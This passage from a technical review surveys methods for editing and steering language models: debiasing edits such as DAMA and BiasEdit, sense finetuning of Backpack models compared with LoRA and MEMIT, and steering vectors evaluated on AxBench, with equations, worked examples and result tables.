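The test separates stereotype from meaning. Human annotators had scored each profession from −1 (female) to 1 (male), once for how strongly a stereotype links it to a gender ($x_s$) and once for how far its definition does ($x_f$). Limisiewicz and colleagues fitted the equation

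$$p(\text{he}) - p(\text{she}) = a_s x_s + a_f x_f + b$$

"Lifeguard" is gender-neutral by definition but has a male stereotype score of 0.6. Before the edit, $a_s$ was 0.235 and $b$ was 0.072, so the equation predicts that "he" will be 21 percentage points more likely than "she". After the edit, the values were −0.005 and −0.006, so it predicts that "she" will be about 1 point more likely. This result is for professions not used in the editing procedure, whereas a Backpack edit covers only the words on the editor's list.

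However, the edit also removed most of the legitimate effect of a word's meaning, such as the fact that "actress" is female by definition. The coefficient $a_f$, which measures this effect, fell from 0.320 to 0.038. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 26.1 to 28.9, but scores on question-answering tests changed little. In the larger LLaMA models, DAMA was milder but no more selective. At 65 billion parameters, it reduced $a_s$ by 26% and $a_f$ by 21%. A sense edit avoids this problem because it does not change the sense vectors of "actress".

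Limisiewicz and colleagues also tried two alternatives on the 7-billion-parameter model. MEMIT lowered $a_s$ only to 0.209. LoRA finetuning lowered it to 0.144 but almost doubled the perplexity, to 51.1. DAMA was less effective on other tests of bias. On StereoSet, where the model chooses between stereotyped and anti-stereotyped completions of a sentence, DAMA reduced the model's preference for the stereotype only from 71.9% to 69.3%.

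*BiasEdit* (Xu, Xu et al., 2025) targeted StereoSet directly. It trained small networks to predict weight changes that make sentences such as "Girls tend to be more soft than boys" and "Girls tend to be more determined than boys" equally likely. A second term in the training objective discourages changes to the probability of meaningless versions, such as "Girls tend to be more fish than boys". In Llama3-8B, the preference for gender stereotypes fell from 72.3% to 49.2%, close to the ideal of 50%. The best older method tested lowered it only to 65.5%.

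The edit considerably weakened some of Llama3-8B's other abilities. The share of comparisons in which the model preferred a sensible sentence to a meaningless one fell by 13.4 points, from 95.8%. Its accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, fell from 70.0% to 65.2%, although two other general tests changed less. It is also unclear how well the edits generalise. The networks compute their edits from batches of the test sentences, so the main scores mostly measure bias on sentences used to make the edits. Xu and colleagues also ran a test with synonyms, but the unedited models already had gender scores between 45% and 53% on it, which left little bias to remove. On this test, the edit moved Mistral-7B away from balance, from 48.2% to 58.2%.

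Steering can change which gender's words a model prefers while leaving the original gender recoverable from its activations. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) tried to switch the gender in Llama-2-7B's final activations, which is a different goal from balancing two pronouns. Simple vector addition made words of the target gender more likely in 92.6% of cases, but a classifier trained on the changed activations could still recover the original gender 99.3% of the time, up from 78.1% before steering. The paper's own method switched the preference in 99.2% of cases and lowered recovery to 63.3%, but a classifier's accuracy at identifying the profession also fell, from 56.2% to 49.5%.

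Balancing pronouns doesn't guarantee unbiased text, either. *LoRA for Gender-Inclusive Rewriting and Activation Steering for Counter-Narrative Generation* (2026) describes steering Gemma-3-4B to counter stereotyped statements. Given "Boys are careless", the model removed the reference to boys but extended the insult to everyone, writing that people of all gender identities lack awareness and responsibility.

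The right target for an edit can also shift as developers keep training a model. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) asked successive versions of OLMo 3 to write stories about people with given occupations. Each stage of training after the base model raised the odds that the model made the person female. Compared with the US workforce, its choices leaned female except in heavily male-dominated occupations. An edit that corrects a male bias in a base model could therefore make the finished chat model less balanced. An editor also has to decide whether balance means equal probabilities or matching the workforce's actual proportions.

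The DAMA and BiasEdit experiments do not include a Backpack, and the English and Chinese Backpack experiments apply only null-space projection to dense models. *Model Editing with Canonical Examples* does test both kinds of model on pronoun bias, using sense finetuning for the Backpack and MEMIT for the dense models. A direct test of sense scaling against DAMA should include words such as "actress", for which the model should keep its pronoun preference.

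## Correcting a model from one example: sense finetuning, LoRA and MEMIT

Scaling a sense vector only strengthens or weakens what it already contributes, which is usually not enough to correct a fact. For example, a small Backpack that has never learned the capital of Nauru may have no sense vector that gives the right name a high score, so an editor has to change a vector's direction as well as its length.

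### Moving an association by hand

In *Backpack Language Models*, Hewitt and colleagues changed the maker of the MacBook from Apple to HP by editing every sense vector of the word "MacBook". Let $c$ be one of these vectors, $r$ the embedding of "Apple" and $a$ the embedding of "HP". The part of $c$ that lies along $r$ is

$$\frac{c^\top r}{\|r\|^2}\,r$$

Subtracting it leaves a vector at right angles to $r$, which no longer contributes to the logit of "Apple". The editor then adds a multiple of $a$, chosen so that "HP" gains the score that "Apple" had. Adding $t\,a$ raises the score of "HP" by $t\,\|a\|^2$, and setting this equal to $c^\top r$ gives $t = c^\top r/\|a\|^2$. The whole edit is

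$$\tilde c = c - \frac{c^\top r}{\|r\|^2}\,r + \frac{c^\top r}{\|a\|^2}\,a$$

As an example in two dimensions, let $r = (2, 0)$, $a = (0, 3)$ and $c = (1.5, 0.5)$. The sense gives "Apple" a score of 3 and "HP" a score of 1.5. Removing the part along $r$ leaves $(0, 0.5)$, and adding a third of $a$ gives $(0, 1.5)$. "Apple" now scores 0 and "HP" scores 4.5. If a sense had no influence on "Apple" before the edit, $c^\top r = 0$, so the edit does not change it.

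The formula printed in the paper divides by the squared length of one of Apple's sense vectors, but a projection needs $\|r\|^2$, the squared length of Apple's embedding. If the paper's denominator is $D$, the score left for "Apple" in the example would be $3\,(1 - 4/D)$, which is zero only if $D$ is 4. With $D = 2$ the score would be −3, and with $D = 16$ it would be 2.25. Hewitt and colleagues describe the step as a projection, and their scaling factor for "HP" also works only with $\|r\|^2$, so the denominator is probably a misprint.

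Even the correct formula has side effects, because the embeddings of two computer makers are unlikely to be at right angles. If $a$ is $(1, 2)$ instead, the edited sense is $(0.6, 1.7)$ and "Apple" keeps a score of 1.2. For any word $y$ with embedding $e_y$, the score changes by

$$(c^\top r)\left(\frac{a^\top e_y}{\|a\|^2} - \frac{r^\top e_y}{\|r\|^2}\right)$$

Words with embeddings similar to Apple's therefore lose score too, whether or not they have anything to do with who makes the MacBook.

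The edit changes only the sense vectors of "MacBook", so the model's predictions stay exactly the same in any text without that word. ROME doesn't guarantee this, because its update also changes the layer's output for other subjects. But leaving other texts unchanged also limits the edit, since a text about HP's laptops becomes no more likely to mention the MacBook. The new fact therefore works in only one direction, as it does with ROME.

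The evidence for this method is three samples of generated text, which Hewitt and colleagues call a qualitative proof of concept. In one, the model writes about the MacBook and then about HP's "Linux-based computing strategy". In another, after a similar edit to the quarterback Tom Brady's team, the model completes "I was thinking about Brady's role on" with "the Colts". The third contains the phrase "15-year flood of HP available laptops". The new associations clearly appear, but Hewitt and colleagues report no success rate and no test on related facts.

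### Six datasets with one example per behaviour

*Model Editing with Canonical Examples* replaces the hand-made edit with training and measures the result. A canonical example is one short, simple statement of a behaviour that the editor wants or does not want. The model learns from that statement alone, and the test uses longer or more complicated text. Hewitt and colleagues assembled six datasets of this kind:

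| Dataset | Example used for the edit | Test text | Condition for success | Examples / tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | "The capital of Romania is Bucuresti" | A paragraph that leads up to the capital | At least 20% on the capital | 119 / 583 |
| CEOs | "The CEO of Renault is Luca de Meo" | A paragraph that leads up to the CEO | At least 5% on the name | 86 / 403 |
| Stereotypes | "Coldhearted" as an attribute of researchers, to be avoided | A natural sentence with the same stereotype | Less than 0.1% on the attribute | 1,053 / 1,053 |
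| Pronoun bias | "The nurse said", followed by "he" or "she" | Other sentences about the same professions | Probabilities within a factor of 1.5 | 20 / 360 |
| Verb agreement | "The pilots screen incoming flight data", as opposed to "screens" | Sentences with more complex grammar | Correct form 16 times as likely | 240 / 360 |
| Recent entities | A paragraph about the singer Phoebe Bridgers | The start of her Wikipedia article, up to a name | At least 5% on the name | 76 / 486 |

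The example and test differ most in length for the capitals, where the example has about 10 tokens and the test paragraph, written by GPT-4, has about 110. The expected answer for Romania is "Bucuresti", so a model that prefers "Bucharest" may fail. For verb agreement, the paper's formula for success has the wrong sign, so it would count a model as successful even if the correct form were only a sixteenth as likely as the wrong one. The paper's text gives the stricter condition shown in the table.

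Hewitt and colleagues chose the training settings on one set of examples and tests, then trained again on a separate set to get the reported results. Someone editing a new list of facts is in a similar position, because they can't tune the settings on the answers. Hewitt and colleagues trained for at most ten passes through the examples and kept the last version of the model that met the degradation bound, the cap on how much the loss on general text may rise. This procedure avoids the one-fact-at-a-time training that *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* criticises in older comparisons.

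### LoRA and MEMIT on dense transformers

For dense models, Hewitt and colleagues compared MEMIT with full finetuning, which adjusts every weight, and with LoRA. For each chosen matrix $M$, LoRA freezes the original numbers and trains two thin matrices whose product it adds:

$$M' = M + QR$$

If $M$ has 768 rows and 3,072 columns, it contains about 2.4 million numbers. With a rank of 8, $Q$ has 8 columns and $R$ has 8 rows, so together they contain about 31,000 numbers. The small rank limits how many independent directions the update can change. ROME's correction has the same form with rank one, but it is computed with a formula instead of gradient descent. Hewitt and colleagues applied LoRA to the feed-forward matrices, which MEMIT also edits.

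The experiments covered seven Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with $\epsilon = 0.0001$. LoRA did best on average and full finetuning did worst. No method made a meaningful difference on stereotypes or recent entities. On the hard negatives for pronoun bias, where a text has already established a person's pronoun, LoRA and full finetuning made the models noticeably worse at repeating it. MEMIT did the least damage on hard negatives and usually improved performance on them slightly, but it corrected less of the target behaviour.

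MEMIT's results depended mostly on whether it received a label marking the subject. In the test without one, Hewitt and colleagues treated the whole opening, such as "The nurse said", as the subject. These are the gains in success rate for the 6.9-billion-parameter model, in percentage points:

| Dataset | MEMIT, text only | MEMIT, subject marked |
|---|---|---|
| Capitals | 2.7 | 21.0 |
| CEOs | 1.7 | 21.8 |
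| Pronoun bias | 7.3 | 32.2 |
| Stereotypes | −0.1 | 0.8 |
| Verb agreement | 1.2 | −0.2 |
| Recent entities | −0.1 | not tested |

This may be because MEMIT ties the new answer to the activations at the subject's last token. If the subject is "The nurse said", that token is "said", and a longer sentence about a nurse may contain nothing similar. Marking only "nurse" as the subject ties the answer to a word that also occurs in the test sentence. Marking a country or a profession takes little effort, so the second column better shows what an editor could achieve with MEMIT on capitals, CEOs and pronouns. The subject of a grammatical rule is harder to identify, and marking one did not help with verb agreement.

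### How sense finetuning works

Sense finetuning automates what an editor of a Backpack does by hand, which is to find the few sense vectors responsible for a prediction and change them. The 170-million-parameter Backpack has 804,112 sense vectors, so the first step is to choose among them. For each canonical example, the method adds up the weight $\alpha_{tc}$ that the model gives to sense $c$ while predicting each token $t$ of the continuation. It then subtracts a penalty for senses that the model uses in ordinary text:

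$$\text{importance}(c) = \sum_{t}\alpha_{tc} - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{R}\Big[\sum_{t}\alpha_{tc}\Big]$$

The expectation is the average total weight of the sense in a passage of general text $R$, and $\lambda$ is usually 1,000. If the example has two continuations, such as "he" and "she", the first sum covers both.

Suppose a sense of "is" has a weight of 0.30 in the example and an average of 0.001 in general text. Its importance is $0.30 - 1 = -0.70$. A sense of a rare word with a weight of 0.20 in the example and an average of 0.00001 scores $0.20 - 0.01 = 0.19$. The method would pick the second sense, because changing it affects far fewer other texts.

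The procedure continues as follows:

1. Keep the highest-scoring senses for each example. The number is a setting, which Hewitt and colleagues varied between 5 and 12.
2. Pool the senses chosen for all the examples and freeze the rest of the model, including the transformer that computes the weights.
3. Give each chosen sense its own trainable correction $\Delta c$. This is necessary because one small network produces all the sense vectors, and changing that network would alter every word.
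4. Train the corrections on the canonical examples, with a KL penalty that keeps the model's predictions on general text close to the original ones.

Since the logits are a weighted sum of sense vectors, the gradient has a simple form. For one target token $y$, the loss is $-\log p(y)$, and differentiating it gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial c} = -\alpha_c\Big(e_y - \sum_w p(w)\,e_w\Big)$$

A gradient descent step therefore moves the sense towards the embedding of the correct word and away from the average embedding of the words the model currently predicts. The step size depends on the weight $\alpha_c$ and shrinks as the model becomes more confident in $y$.

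For pronoun bias, the loss is the absolute difference between $\log p(\text{he})$ and $\log p(\text{she})$. The averages cancel, so the sense moves only along $e_{he} - e_{she}$, in whichever direction reduces the imbalance. This is the same gender direction that an editor would look for in a list of scores. In one example, senses of "sheriff" gave higher scores to words like "her" after training.

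In another example, the canonical statement is "The capital of Nauru is Yaren". The tokeniser splits the country's name, and the method chooses senses of the fragment "aur". After training, these senses give higher scores to "Y" and "aren", the two pieces of the capital's name. Any other word whose pieces include "aur" shares these senses, so the correction can also affect text unrelated to Nauru.

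Whether the new fact appears in a longer text depends on the frozen transformer, which sets the weight of each sense. Suppose training raises a sense's score for the capital by 20. If the sense has a weight of 0.2 in the canonical example, the capital's logit rises by 4 and its odds rise by a factor of 55. In a paragraph where the weight is 0.05, the logit rises by 1 and the odds by a factor of 2.7. The correction always raises the capital's logit, but the increase may be too small to change the model's output.

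### Results on the Backpack

Hewitt and colleagues tried 25 combinations of settings for each method and task on the 170-million-parameter Backpack and averaged the final results over ten runs. The table gives the original success rate and the gains, in percentage points, at the loosest and strictest bounds.

| Dataset | Before | Full, $\epsilon=0.001$ | LoRA, $\epsilon=0.001$ | Senses, $\epsilon=0.001$ | Full, $\epsilon=0.00001$ | LoRA, $\epsilon=0.00001$ | Senses, $\epsilon=0.00001$ |
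|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | 9.9 | 4.9 | 3.4 | 8.2 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 2.6 |
| CEOs | 3.1 | 5.3 | 0.4 | 4.9 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 1.6 |
| Stereotypes | 76.3 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 7.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.9 |
| Pronoun bias | 9.2 | 5.2 | −0.9 | 13.9 | −0.5 | −0.8 | 12.0 |
| Verb agreement | 56.4 | 16.7 | 15.7 | 16.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.6 |
| Recent entities | 23.0 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Mean of all six | 29.6 | 5.7 | 3.4 | 8.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 4.8 |

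At the middle bound, the average gains were 0.8 points for full finetuning, 0.6 for LoRA and 6.0 for sense finetuning. As the bound tightened from 0.001 to 0.00001, full finetuning lost almost all of its gain, while sense finetuning kept more than half.

Pronoun bias and verb agreement account for 78% of the average at the strictest bound. On the other four datasets, the mean gain was 1.6 points for sense finetuning and 0.6 for full finetuning. Sense finetuning's lead on capitals, 2.6 to 2.0, is within the margin of error, since full finetuning's figure has a standard error of 0.4. At the loosest bound, full finetuning matched sense finetuning on CEOs and verb agreement, within the margin of error, and did slightly better on recent entities.

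Most factual corrections failed with every method. At the loosest bound, sense finetuning raised the success rate on capitals from 9.9% to 18.1%, so the model still gave the right capital a probability below 20% in more than four out of five paragraphs. At the strictest bound, the gain was 2.6 percentage points, or about 15 of the 583 paragraphs.

Recent entities are difficult for a different reason. The training paragraph and the Wikipedia article describe the same person or company, but a name used in the test may not appear in the training paragraph. No method improved the Backpack by more than 1.1 points on this dataset.

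It is also unclear which senses produced the gain on verb agreement. Chen and Kim studied the same Backpack in a student project, *Interpretability and Controllability of Backpack LMs*, and found that much of the information about singular and plural verbs lies in senses of common words. Sense 5 of "the" strongly lowers the scores of plural verbs. Multiplying it by a number between −0.5 and 2 shifted the model's choice of verb, whereas changing the senses of the subject had a weak effect. The importance score penalises senses of words as common as "the", so sense finetuning may have corrected the verbs by changing other senses.

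The LoRA baseline may be weaker on a Backpack than on an ordinary transformer. Hewitt and colleagues applied LoRA to the transformer's feed-forward matrices, but a Backpack's transformer only sets how much weight each sense receives. If no sense gives "Yaren" a high score, reweighting the senses can't do much to make it likely. LoRA applied to the network that produces the senses would be a more demanding test. Full finetuning can change that network, and it beat LoRA on average at all three bounds.

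The search for settings also added noise. Sense finetuning gained 1.6 points on CEOs at the strictest bound but only 0.6 at the middle bound. Any model that meets the strictest bound also meets the middle one, so a better search would have found a gain of at least 1.6 points at both.

The Backpack results do not include MEMIT, so they can't show whether sense finetuning is better than locate-and-edit. With marked subjects, MEMIT gained 21.0 points on capitals, but in a dense model about 40 times as large as the Backpack and trained on different text. Pythia-160M is close to the Backpack in size, but the test with marked subjects covered only the largest Pythia model. The 124-million-parameter transformer from *Backpack Language Models* would have been a suitable comparison because it was trained on the same text as the Backpack. Running MEMIT on it with marked subjects, at all three bounds,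 would answer much of the question.

### What happens to similar texts

A sense edit can meet a strict limit on the average rise in loss on general text because it concentrates its effects on particular words. Finetuning that changes weights shared by all texts has no comparable way to limit how much its damage raises the average loss.

To find damage near the edit, Hewitt and colleagues measured how much the loss rose on the hard negatives. For stereotypes, these were dictionary definitions of the groups concerned; for verb agreement, ordinary sentences with the same subjects and verbs; and for CEOs, the heads of companies outside the training set.

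Sense finetuning raised the loss on hard negatives by an average of 2.2 nats at the loosest bound, 0.4 at the middle one and 0.0 at the strictest. LoRA never raised it by more than 0.3 on average, and full finetuning lowered it slightly. At the loosest bound, sense finetuning damaged definitions most, raising their loss by 7.2 nats from 51.9, which makes a typical definition about 1,300 times less likely. The loss rose by 5.4 nats for sentences about verbs and 0.2 for cities other than the capital, and did not rise for pronouns.

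The training objective may explain why stereotypes fared worst. It lowers $\log p$ of the unwanted attribute. Because $\log p$ has no lower bound and its gradient does not shrink as the attribute becomes unlikely, training can keep pushing the sense away from that word, and from words with similar embeddings, long after the probability has fallen below 0.1%. An objective that stopped at that threshold might do less harm.

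For capitals, the architecture causes the damage. A corrected sense of a country's name raises the capital's score wherever the model uses that sense, including in a paragraph about the country's second city. Only changing the weight the model gives that sense can reduce the effect, and sense finetuning doesn't change these weights. This problem doesn't arise with pronouns because the model can copy a pronoun already in the text, and the correction is apparently too small to override it.

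Sense finetuning therefore looks best at the strictest bound, where it gained 4.8 points with almost no measured damage to similar texts. At the loosest bound, its average gain was larger but came with side effects that the other two methods mostly avoided.

### Using a small Backpack to correct GPT-J

Sense finetuning needs sense vectors, which ordinary transformers lack. Hewitt and colleagues worked around this by finetuning the small Backpack and adding the resulting change in its predictions to GPT-J, a dense model 35 times its size:

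$$\log p'_{\text{GPT-J}} = \log p_{\text{GPT-J}} + \beta\,\big(\log p_{\text{BP, edited}} - \log p_{\text{BP, original}}\big) + \text{constant}$$

The constant makes the probabilities add up to one. The factor $\beta$ is as close to 1 as the degradation bound allows. GPT-J's weights do not change, so the correction lasts only while the Backpack runs alongside it. The two models must also divide text into the same tokens, which is why Hewitt and colleagues chose GPT-J.

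The formula appears to require two runs of the Backpack. But the edited and original versions have the same weights on their senses, and differ only in the corrections $\Delta c$. The logit of each word $y$ in GPT-J therefore changes by

$$\beta\sum_{c}\alpha_c\,e_y^\top\Delta c$$

One run of the Backpack's transformer is enough to compute this, and the transformer does most of the work.

The same increase in a logit can have a larger effect in GPT-J than in the Backpack. Suppose an edit adds 1.5 to the logit of a capital. If the Backpack gave that capital a probability of 1%, the edit raises it to about 4%, which still fails the 20% test. If GPT-J gave it 10%, the edit raises it to 33%, which passes. The gains on capitals were larger for GPT-J than for the Backpack at all three bounds, for example 4.2 points compared with 2.6 at the strictest.

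On pronoun bias, however, GPT-J gained 4.7 points, compared with 12.0 for the Backpack. A correction that balances the Backpack's pronouns may not balance GPT-J's. For example, if the log-odds of "he" over "she" are 1.5 in the Backpack and 2.5 in GPT-J, subtracting 1.5 from both leaves "he" 2.7 times as likely as "she" in GPT-J, well above the permitted factor of 1.5.

For comparison, Hewitt and colleagues also finetuned GPT-J directly. These are the average gains in success rate over the six datasets, in percentage points:

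| Bound on the rise in loss | Full finetuning of GPT-J | LoRA on GPT-J | GPT-J with the edited Backpack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 11.5 | 10.8 | 8.3 |
| 0.0001 | 2.3 | 6.1 | 5.6 |
| 0.00001 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 4.1 |

The edited Backpack did best only at the strictest bound, where it did no measurable harm to hard negatives. Nearly half of its total gain there came from verb agreement. On capitals it gained 4.2 points compared with 3.5 for LoRA, a difference smaller than LoRA's standard error of 1.1. At the middle bound, LoRA was clearly better at correcting facts, gaining 11.1 points on capitals and 16.6 on CEOs, compared with 6.4 and 1.0 for the edited Backpack. The edited Backpack also raised the loss on hard negatives there by 0.5 nats on average, while LoRA did not.

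The direct finetuning of GPT-J may have been at a disadvantage at the strictest bound. LoRA's gain on CEOs fell from 16.6 points at the middle bound to 0.0 at the strictest. A drop that abrupt suggests that the search may have missed a suitable learning rate. The search covered only 10 combinations of settings, compared with 25 for the Backpack. The GPT-J runs also stored numbers in a 16-bit format with two or three significant digits, while the Backpack runs used 32 bits. At the lower precision, rounding can erase very small changes to a weight, which matters most when the bound permits no larger ones. Precision can't be the full explanation, though, since full finetuning also gained almost nothing on the Backpack at the strictest bound.

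MEMIT is missing from this comparison too, although its developers had used GPT-J as one of their main test models. Running MEMIT with marked subjects would have directly compared a small editable model with the best locate-and-edit method of the time.

### Later work

No independent group appears to have published a replication of sense finetuning. A 2023 workshop paper, *Teaching language models with canonical examples*, reports the same main findings, but it is an earlier version of the same work. No later paper seems to have used the canonical-examples datasets, so newer editors that build on MEMIT, such as AlphaEdit, have no results on them.

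Two papers from 2026 report related experiments. Skianis and colleagues reran the word-similarity tests on the released Backpack and found the same pattern as the original paper, then ran gender debiasing on Backpacks of their own, but they did not finetune any senses or edit any facts. Sense finetuning would be interesting to try on their differential Backpack, because its weights can be negative. A sense trained to raise the score of a capital would lower that score wherever its weight was negative, so the model could suppress the capital in a paragraph about another city. The same property could reverse a correction in a text where it should apply. Cruz and Aji (2026), in *Sense Representations Are Inducible Interfaces*, add sense vectors to already trained transformers, but their editing experiments only slightly strengthen one sense at a time during generation.

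Nobody seems to have tested a long series of edits on a Backpack either. Hewitt and colleagues trained on between 20 and 1,053 examples together, whereas a model in use would receive corrections one after another. The architecture may limit interference between edits, because corrections to the senses of different words change separate parameters and the transformer that computes the weights stays frozen. An edit about Nauru therefore can't disturb an edit about Renault in a text that mentions only Renault. But edits would interfere where examples share words or fragments of words, and a long list of names would contain many shared fragments.

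## Steering the topic of a text: codebook features and steering vectors

The topic of a text depends on word choices across many sentences, while correcting a fact or balancing pronouns can require changing only one prediction. Most methods for steering a topic therefore intervene at every token during generation, whether they use steering vectors, codes or reweighted sense vectors.

### Building a steering vector

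Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, tested a widely used recipe called contrastive activation addition:

1. Collect pairs of texts that begin with the same prompt. One continuation shows the target behaviour and the other does not.
2. Run the model on every text and save the activation at one layer, $h_i^+$ or $h_i^-$.
3. Average the differences between the paired activations to get the steering vector $v$.
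4. Use separate examples to choose the layer and the strength $\alpha$.
5. During generation, add $\alpha v$ to the activations at that layer and let the later layers continue from there.

In symbols, the vector is

$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(h_i^+ - h_i^-\big)$$

For topics and other concepts, Wu and colleagues use a looser contrast in AxBench. A language model writes 72 answers that incorporate the concept, and the model to be steered writes 72 ordinary answers to other instructions. The steering vector is the difference between the two groups' average activations.

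Averaging removes differences that vary from example to example, but not those that all the examples share. Suppose each activation has only two numbers. Two answers about football have activations (5, 2) and (7, 2), which average to (6, 2), and two ordinary answers have (1, 1) and (3, 1), which average to (2, 1). The steering vector is the difference between the averages, (4, 1). If the first number represents football and the second an informal tone, adding the vector also makes the text more informal.

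Tan and colleagues tried every layer and found that the best one hardly varied between datasets, so they used layer 13 of the 32 in Llama-2-7b-Chat throughout. Strength is harder to carry over, because the typical length of an activation differs between layers and models. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, therefore also reports it relative to the average activation length $r$ at the chosen layer:

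$$\eta = \frac{|\alpha|\,\|v\|}{r}$$

A vector of length 4 added to activations with an average length of 40 gives $\eta = 0.1$ when $\alpha$ is 1.

The effect of a steering vector depends heavily on its strength. Suppose a vector raises only the logit of "goal", a word that normally has a probability of 0.1%. Raising the logit by 0.5 gives about 0.2 occurrences in a 128-token answer, too few to notice. Raising it by 3 gives 2.5 occurrences, and raising it by 5 gives about 17. A real steering vector changes many logits at once, so users have to find a good strength by trial and error.

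*A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) describes how, at high steering strengths, the activations drift away from those the model normally produces and the text becomes less fluent and more repetitive. One remedy is to rescale each steered activation to its original length. Wu and colleagues found that raising the strength made answers less relevant to the instruction with every method they tested. When they steered the earlier layers, the concept also began to disappear again once the strength was too high.

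### Steering compared with prompting and finetuning

AxBench uses 500 concepts to test how well each method detects a concept in existing text and how well it steers. The detection score below is the probability that a method rates a text with the concept higher than one without it. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the concept, relevance and fluency scores, and ranges from 0 to 2. The last column averages results over two layers in each of the two Gemma-2 models.

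| Method | Detection | Steering, 2B, layer 10 | Steering, 9B, layer 20 | Steering, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.698 | 1.075 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (trained change to activations) | not tested | 0.701 | 0.777 | 0.741 |
| LoRA finetuning | not tested | 0.637 | 0.602 | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (direction trained to detect and steer) | 0.938 | 0.633 | 0.630 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.297 | 0.322 | 0.239 |
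| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.177 | 0.191 | 0.165 |
| Linear classifier's direction | 0.940 | 0.095 | 0.108 | 0.098 |

A fluent, relevant answer that only partly expresses the concept scores 1.5. If every successful answer scored 1.5 and every other answer 0, the averages would mean that prompting succeeded in about 60% of answers and the difference in means in about 16%.

The difference in means detects concepts better than prompting does but steers far worse. A linear classifier's direction detects concepts almost as well as the difference in means, but steering along it barely works. So a direction that reliably identifies football texts may still be a poor way to produce them. ReFT-r1 steered much better because its training also rewards the model for writing the desired answers.

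Sparse autoencoders supply directions without labelled examples. An encoder turns an activation $x$ into a long list of feature values $z(x)$, nearly all of them zero, and a decoder rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of one stored vector $w_f$ per feature. To steer, the user sets feature $f$ to a chosen value $\alpha$ and keeps the part of the activation that the autoencoder failed to rebuild. Because the decoder is linear, this amounts to

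$$x' = x + \big(\alpha - z_f(x)\big)\,w_f$$

which is a steering vector that pushes less where the feature is already active. (Wu and colleagues simply add $\alpha w_f$.)

Someone still has to work out what each feature represents. AxBench took its labels from an automatic pipeline that often describes single words and misses broader themes, which Wu and colleagues say partly explains the low scores. *Steering LLMs?* instead used tags that users had given their posts on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. The paper matched each feature to the tag whose posts activated it most consistently, such as "baseball", and kept the 50 best matches per forum. Steering with these features scored close to AxBench's LoRA result but below prompting, which also improved with the simpler labels. However, AxBench tested LoRA on a different set of concepts, and keeping only the best matches favours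 popular topics with clear features. Some autoencoder features therefore steer well, but a user may not find one for the topic they want.

### Inputs on which steering fails or backfires

An average score can hide large differences between inputs. Tan and colleagues measured these differences on 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions, mostly about personality and behaviour. For each question, they varied the steering strength from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a line to the logit of the intended answer minus the logit of the other answer. A negative slope means the vector pushes the model away from the intended answer. If steering raises the logit difference by 3 on half the questions and lowers it by 1 on the other half, the average is still a gain of 1.

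In several datasets, almost half of the questions had negative slopes. Part of the variation came from the answer format. Some vectors worked better when the intended answer was "A" and others when it was "B", although both were equally common in the training pairs. Vectors built with one prompt usually still worked with a different system or user prompt, but their effect was weaker on average, and they failed for some concepts.

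*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) examined the training activations for 36 such datasets to find what predicts unreliable steering. Steering was more reliable when the differences $h_i^+ - h_i^-$ pointed in similar directions, and when the vector separated the positive activations cleanly from the negative ones. If 100 differences of length 1 point in unrelated directions, their average has a length of only about 0.1 and its direction is mostly chance. A user can check both properties before generating any text. Changing the format of the training prompts changed the vector's direction but had little effect on its performance.

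Raj tested whether a steering strength that seems safe stays safe on new data. The experiments covered seven behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal, in four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. For each behaviour, Raj chose the strength with the largest effect among those that kept accuracy loss on three general benchmarks within a limit. That strength passed if, on fresh questions, it reliably affected the behaviour and kept the loss on every benchmark within the limit.

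| Permitted loss of accuracy | Settings that passed on new data |
|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 37.5% |
| 3 percentage points | 72.7% |
| 5 percentage points | 76.8% |

The sizes of the behavioural effects carried over well from the selection data to the new data, with a rank correlation of 0.945. Most of the difficulty was in predicting the damage.

The strictest limit may also reject harmless settings, because Raj requires the lower end of a confidence interval to stay within the limit and the benchmark samples have at most 1,500 questions. If steering makes 3% of the answers correct and another 3% incorrect, the true loss is zero, but the lower end of the interval is still slightly more than 1 point below zero. This matters less at the looser limits. Even settings that passed sometimes damaged abilities outside the three benchmarks, and their effects on multiple-choice answers did not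 always appear in free writing.

### Results from 2026

Newer methods train a network to compute the change to the activations, and some now beat prompting on AxBench. *Beyond Steering Vector* (2026) introduced FLAS, which takes a description of the concept and moves each activation along a learned path. On concepts absent from its training data, FLAS scored 1.015 on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, compared with 0.762 for prompting. On the 9-billion-parameter model, the scores were 1.113 and 1.091. The lead shrank from 0.253 to 0.022 because prompting improved more with model size.

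AxBench's score leaves out many side effects. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* tested 23 methods, including FLAS, and also measured their effects on knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness and resistance to harmful requests. On both Gemma models, any activation steering method that expressed concepts more strongly than prompting also caused more side effects overall. When the instructions were in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish, the methods often remained effective at expressing the concept, but relevance and fluency suffered more than in English.

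*On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) reports that instruction tuning makes models resistant to activation steering, which may explain some of the low scores on chat models. In its experiments, prompting and finetuning were better than steering at adding a concept but failed at removing one. There is therefore more reason to try steering for keeping a topic out of a text than for bringing one in.

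### How codebook features work

Tamkin and colleagues wanted internal states that a user could switch on without searching for a layer and a strength. Their codebooks usually hold 10,000 codes. For an activation $a$, the model computes its cosine similarity to every code $c_i$, takes the set $S$ of the $k$ most similar codes, and passes on their sum:

$$\text{sim}(a, c_i) = \frac{a \cdot c_i}{\|a\|\,\|c_i\|}, \qquad a \leftarrow \sum_{i \in S} c_i$$

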